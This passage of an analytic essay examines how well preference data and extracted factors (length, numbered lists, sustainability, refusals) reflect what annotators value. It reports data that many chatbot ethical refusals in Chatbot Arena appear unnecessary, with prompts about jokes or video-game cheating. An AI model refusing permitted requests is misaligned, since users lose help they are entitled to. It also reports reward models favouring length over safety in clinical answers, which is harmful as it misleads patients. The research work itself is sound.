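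Because these are ratings, they may exaggerate the problem for preference pairs. Someone whose scores drift by 20 points from day to day could still choose the same response every time. The researchers worry mainly about questions of value, where developers most want to know what people think.

An unstable preference can still have a reason behind it. Of the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 14 as preferences that the person had constructed on the spot. For example, one participant rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what is on the person's mind. If so, the participant may have had a good motivating reason both times. Even a true explanation written at the time would then be a poor guide to the next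 rating.

Written explanations may even be useful where consistency tests are not. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Reading their explanations might reveal this misunderstanding, but repeating the questions would not, because both annotators could be consistent in their answers.

The greeting is different because annotators may have no preference about it, and so no reason to recover. If asked for a reason, they will probably give one anyway, since people readily explain choices they never made.

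Random labels are less of a problem for a factor extracted from a whole dataset than for the explanation of a single pair. Suppose annotators choose at random in 30 of 100 pairs, and a rule matches 80% of their choices in the other 70. The rule will match 56 of those and about 15 of the random ones. It still fits about 71 of the 100 choices, and it may well describe a reason that many annotators had. But about one in five of the choices it appears to explain were random, and the labels don't show which ones.

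Researchers could estimate how many choices are random by showing annotators the same pairs twice. A person who picks at random will reverse their choice about half the time. If all the other choices stay the same and nobody remembers their earlier answers, 30 random choices in 100 would produce about 15 reversals.

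## When a correct factor still misstates what people value

Suppose an experiment shows that annotators chose answers because they were longer, and the annotators agree that they had length in mind. Length would then correctly explain those choices, but this wouldn't show that people value length. A value is something a person cares about across many situations, and an extracted factor only describes what decided the choices in one set of pairs.

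### Length as a sign of something else

People may treat length as a sign of effort or completeness. Someone who picks the longer of two tax guides without finishing either has chosen it for its length, and would have chosen differently if it had been shorter. But they care about not missing any deductions. If they learned that the second half of the guide repeats the first, they would probably want the shorter one, while someone who valued length itself wouldn't mind the repetition.

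*compar:IA* is the French government's public site for comparing chatbots. A paper about the site, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both responses carefully, or may judge them by length, tone or formatting. It adds that preferences about style are hard to separate from genuine ones.

Data on refusals offer a rough test of whether people value length itself. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and separated ethical refusals ("I cannot help with that request") from technical ones ("I do not have access to real-time data"). An increase in length of one standard deviation raised the win rate by 9 points for ethical refusals and by 2.6 points for technical ones, the latter indistinguishable from zero. If people valued length itself, it should have helped both. A longer ethical refusal can give reasons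 or suggest an alternative, but there is little to add after saying that a model can't look up today's gold price. This fits the idea that length stands in for something else, though each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap between them could be chance.

A stand-in does the most harm where people can't easily check what it stands for. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between answers to clinical cases with ratings of the answers' safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical ratings for both short and long case descriptions. A model trained on such choices could learn to write long answers without becoming safer.

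Length often accompanies something people want, which complicates efforts to stop rewarding it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research that attributes reward models' length bias to two components, how desirable a response is and how much information it contains, rather than to a spurious correlation alone. The same research found that corrections for length often go too far and make the resulting models worse. In its own work on mathematics questions, *One Bias After Another* therefore aims only to stop extra length from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

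### Numbered lists and Yablo's pigeon

A factor can also describe the right cause at the wrong level of detail. The numbered-list rule that Findeis and colleagues tested on PRISM also matched 73.4% of the labels it applied to in AlpacaEval and 62.3% in Chatbot Arena. Even if the lists caused these choices, people might have liked them only because they were easy to follow. The annotator who praised the list format of a cycling route gave this reason.

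The philosopher Stephen Yablo discussed this kind of problem in 1992, using a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, compares two explanations, that she pecked because the target was red and that she pecked because it was scarlet. The scarlet explanation is too specific, since she would also have pecked at crimson. "Because it was coloured" would be too broad, since she ignores blue. Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect, so it should include what made the difference and nothing superfluous.

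Annotators may prefer an answer because it is easy to follow. If so, "uses a numbered list" is too specific to describe what they value, and "is a good answer" is too general. A researcher could test this by writing four versions of the same cooking instructions.

| | Easy to follow | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | Steps in order | Steps out of order |
| Paragraph | Steps in order, clearly separated | Steps scattered through the text |

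If people value lists only because lists are easy to follow, they should like a clear paragraph about as much as a clear list, and more than a muddled list. If they still prefer the clear list to the clear paragraph by a wide margin, they also value the list for some other reason. For example, a cook might want numbered steps to find their place again.

Yablo thought that "scarlet" wasn't a cause of Sophie's peck. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object that this is too strict. If a machine outputs 6 when given either 3 or 22, an input of 3 can still cause the output of 6. *Proportionality* accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On this view, a causal claim can be false because it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist, or it can be true but omit dependences that do. "People chose it because it was a list" could be true and omit that a clear paragraph would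 have worked as well. A developer who relied on that explanation might make a model use lists where they don't belong, such as in a condolence letter.

Extraction methods can favour specific descriptions over abstract ones. Movva and colleagues tell the language model that names their features to use concrete attributes, and give "is helpful" as an example of a description that isn't concrete enough. This is sensible, because a second model has to check each description against the texts. But people's values are often abstract, and a method that requires concrete attributes will tend to report the features of responses that satisfied those values rather than the values themselves.

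### Sustainability where nobody asked for it

The 34-point drop in win rate for Community Alignment responses that emphasised sustainability has at least two possible explanations. The annotators may disvalue sustainability, or they may dislike emphasis on a topic they didn't ask about. Movva and colleagues favour the second explanation.

Their examples mostly support them. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The rejected response said that sustainability should come first even for formal events, and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another user wanted to build their first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy.

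A third example is less clear. The user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response said that environmental concerns were increasingly influential. That response is on topic, but environmental concerns are doubtful as a main cause. The chosen response discussed wellbeing and work-life balance, so the annotator may simply have thought it was the better answer.

All three examples come from prompts that don't mention the environment, where the two readings predict the same choice. New pairs could separate them.

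| Pair | If people disvalue sustainability | If people dislike unrequested emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an elegant outfit, and one response stresses sustainability | That response loses | That response loses |
| The user asks for an eco-friendly outfit, and one response stresses sustainability | That response loses | That response wins |
| The user asks for an elegant outfit, and one response stresses the history of tailoring | Little effect | That response loses |

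Researchers could search the existing data for pairs like those in the second row, since Community Alignment's annotators wrote many of their own prompts. They would probably need new responses for the third row.

Some annotators may have found sustainability irrelevant, while others also disliked it. Movva and colleagues found that the effect of sustainability differed significantly with annotators' politics and with their country. If irrelevance were the whole explanation, politics shouldn't matter much, although people with different politics may have asked different questions. Either way, a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even for users who ask about it, which is the danger Movva and colleagues point out.

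Other preferences hold only up to a threshold. Suppose readers want answers of about 100 words and like an answer less the further it is from that length. If every answer in a dataset has between 150 and 600 words, readers will always prefer the shorter one, and "more concise" will explain every choice. A developer might then train a model to write 20-word answers, but readers would like these less than 150-word answers, because they are 80 words from the ideal length instead of 50. The developer couldn't have learned this from the dataset, since it has no answers under 100 words.

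*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows what can happen when a model applies a preference for brevity without regard to its limits. The study compared models' answers with and without being told that the user prefers short answers. With that information, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna shortened its answers less, from 162 words to 108, and its share fell from 97% to 94%.

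To some extent, the models kept critical items over optional ones. The share of optional items Gemini included fell from 45% to 23%, a much steeper drop than for critical items. But even among answers of the same length, Gemini missed critical items about 10 points more often when it was given the preference. Someone who asks for short answers presumably wants them as short as possible without losing anything they need, and "prefers short answers" leaves out that condition.

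### An average preference that nobody has

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the shorter answer and 40% always choose the longer one. In the pooled data, the shorter answer wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score about 0.4 higher. If we took this to describe a typical annotator, we would conclude that they mildly prefer shorter answers and choose the longer one four times out of ten, which isn't true of anyone in the group.

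Collecting several choices from each person would reveal the mistake, but adding more annotators per pair would not, because we would expect a 60–40 split in either case. Someone who picks the shorter answer 60% of the time has less than a 1% chance of making ten choices in the same direction, whereas everyone in the divided group would do so every time.

Disagreement is common in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They then read a sample of these disagreements to look for causes. The most common was verbosity, which played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those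 from HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements, respectively.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts, and annotators choosing at random would also disagree. The better evidence against random choice is that annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

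Ordinary reward models don't capture these divisions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to predict whether annotators would disagree from the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, assuming that a small gap would indicate disagreement. The predictions were slightly worse than chance. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as its average did better, but were still far from perfect (an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65). The published version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so anyone who extracts factors from it will see less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

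Findeis and colleagues seem to have found two groups with opposite preferences in PRISM. One group ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, and the other, from a different region, ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The first group's rules were to prefer concise responses, while the second's were often to prefer more detailed ones. Each group's rules fitted its own labels best and the other group's poorly.

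This is weaker evidence of opposite values than it seems. The first group's rules came from 30 pairs that Mistral-7b won, and the second group's came from 80 pairs that Llama-2-7b lost. The researchers then tested the rules on the same pairs that produced them. Two groups with identical tastes could yield different rules if the losing responses were rambling in one set of pairs and vague in the other. To show that the groups disagree, researchers would need to have both groups judge the same pairs.

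Community Alignment has enough choices per person for Movva and colleagues to let the weight of each feature vary between annotators. On average, presenting information in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, the largest negative effect in the dataset. The weights for this feature had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, which implies that about 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, despite the strong average preference for bullet points.

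By the same calculation, the weights for sustainability (mean −0.28, standard deviation 0.22) imply that about 10% of annotators favoured responses that emphasised it. Both percentages assume that weights follow a bell curve, which would fit poorly if annotators were split into two camps.

Movva and colleagues also used an annotator's earlier conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs for that person. With 16 conversations, this improved the AUC for predicting the annotator's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from changing a single feature and is some evidence that these differences between people are stable.

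### Refusals and the reversed labels

Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate in Chatbot Arena by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. If these factors were values, the people in Chatbot Arena would want models to comply with harmful requests and those in HH-RLHF would not.

Many of the ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena may have been unnecessary. Pasch ran the prompts that had led to them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30%. The rest included prompts about light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons when the tool hadn't flagged the prompt and 11% when it had, so people were somewhat more tolerant of refusals that had a clear justification. But even those refusals won far less often than ordinary responses, which won 36% of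 comparisons.

People may also object to how models refuse. Technical refusals withhold an answer too, but they won 16% of comparisons, twice as many as ethical refusals. Ethical refusals may do worse because they imply a criticism of the user. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of refusing with 480 people in the United States. Participants imagined an innocent or malicious motive for neutrally worded requests and rated a chatbot's response. They rated full compliance highest whatever the motive. But a general answer without usable details lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

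This suggests that "refuses" is partly too broad, because flat and gentler refusals have very different effects. It may also partly stand in for another factor, since the study's vague answers included no statement that anything was being withheld. Some participants may have liked those answers because they didn't notice the withholding.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions by 37 percentage points. It is unclear whether they corrected the annotators' reasons or overrode them.

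Correcting a label requires evidence that it misreports what the annotator preferred, for example because they clicked the wrong button. Such mistakes can't explain why annotators chose the unsafe response almost every time. Someone who asked for a sexually explicit story, got one and chose it over a refusal probably did prefer it. The reversed label records that this person preferred the refusal, which is almost certainly false. So the researchers overrode the annotators. They had a good reason to, because a company trains one model for everyone, and harmful content can affect people other than the person who asks for it. But that reason comes from a view about what models should do, not from the annotators' choices.

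Whether a response is unsafe is sometimes debatable. One published example is a comic interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who hints that she ate the others. Movva and colleagues count it as unsafe, but plenty of people would call it dark humour. Reversing the same labels affects model ratings as well as training. It changed the Chatbot Arena ratings of 16 out of 30 models by at least 50 points, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 112.

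If annotators were objecting to the wording of refusals, reversal would also teach a reward model to favour the curt or moralising refusals they disliked. A developer could instead collect pairs that set a harmful answer against a tactful refusal, or one refusal against another. People have preferences between refusals. In MultiPref, Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced 20% of the disagreements in their sample to pairs in which both responses refused.

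### Are choices the best evidence of values?

A defender of preference data could reply that choices are still our best evidence of what people value. People often misdescribe their reasons, and a developer who sets their choices aside may have to rely on the developer's own opinions instead. On this view, the reversed labels should worry us more than the original ones.

Choices can reveal things that a list of criteria misses. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Rankings from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 when lawyers from the same pool scored documents against detailed checklists. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, where comparisons put the better document first 66.9% of the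 time and checklists 54.2%. The lawyers evidently responded to something in the documents that the checklists didn't capture. It may have been quality, but Yang and colleagues note that evaluators can also agree because they rely on the same surface cues.

The reply works well for sustainability. The two readings predict different choices when a user asks for an eco-friendly outfit, so collecting more choices can decide between them. The same is true of numbered lists and of the divided group of annotators. In these cases the choices were sound evidence, and the mistake was to generalise from too few kinds of pair or to ignore who made each choice.

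This defence works less well for the clinical answers. Someone who picks a long answer without seeing that it is dangerous hasn't shown that they value length more than safety. Collecting more choices from people who can't see the danger would repeat the error. A defender could reasonably appeal to the choice people would make if they knew which answer was dangerous. But then a doctor has to identify the danger first, and the original choices are no longer the best evidence of what people value.

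Refusals are the hardest case for the reply, because Chatbot Arena asked annotators only which response to their own request they preferred. A person can enjoy an explicit story and also think that a chatbot shouldn't write one for a child. Researchers could ask the same people to choose a rule for all users, but it would be better to ask before they see any responses. When Zheng and colleagues asked participants what was ethically appropriate, the type of response they had just received strongly predicted their answers, even after the researchers accounted for the user's motive.
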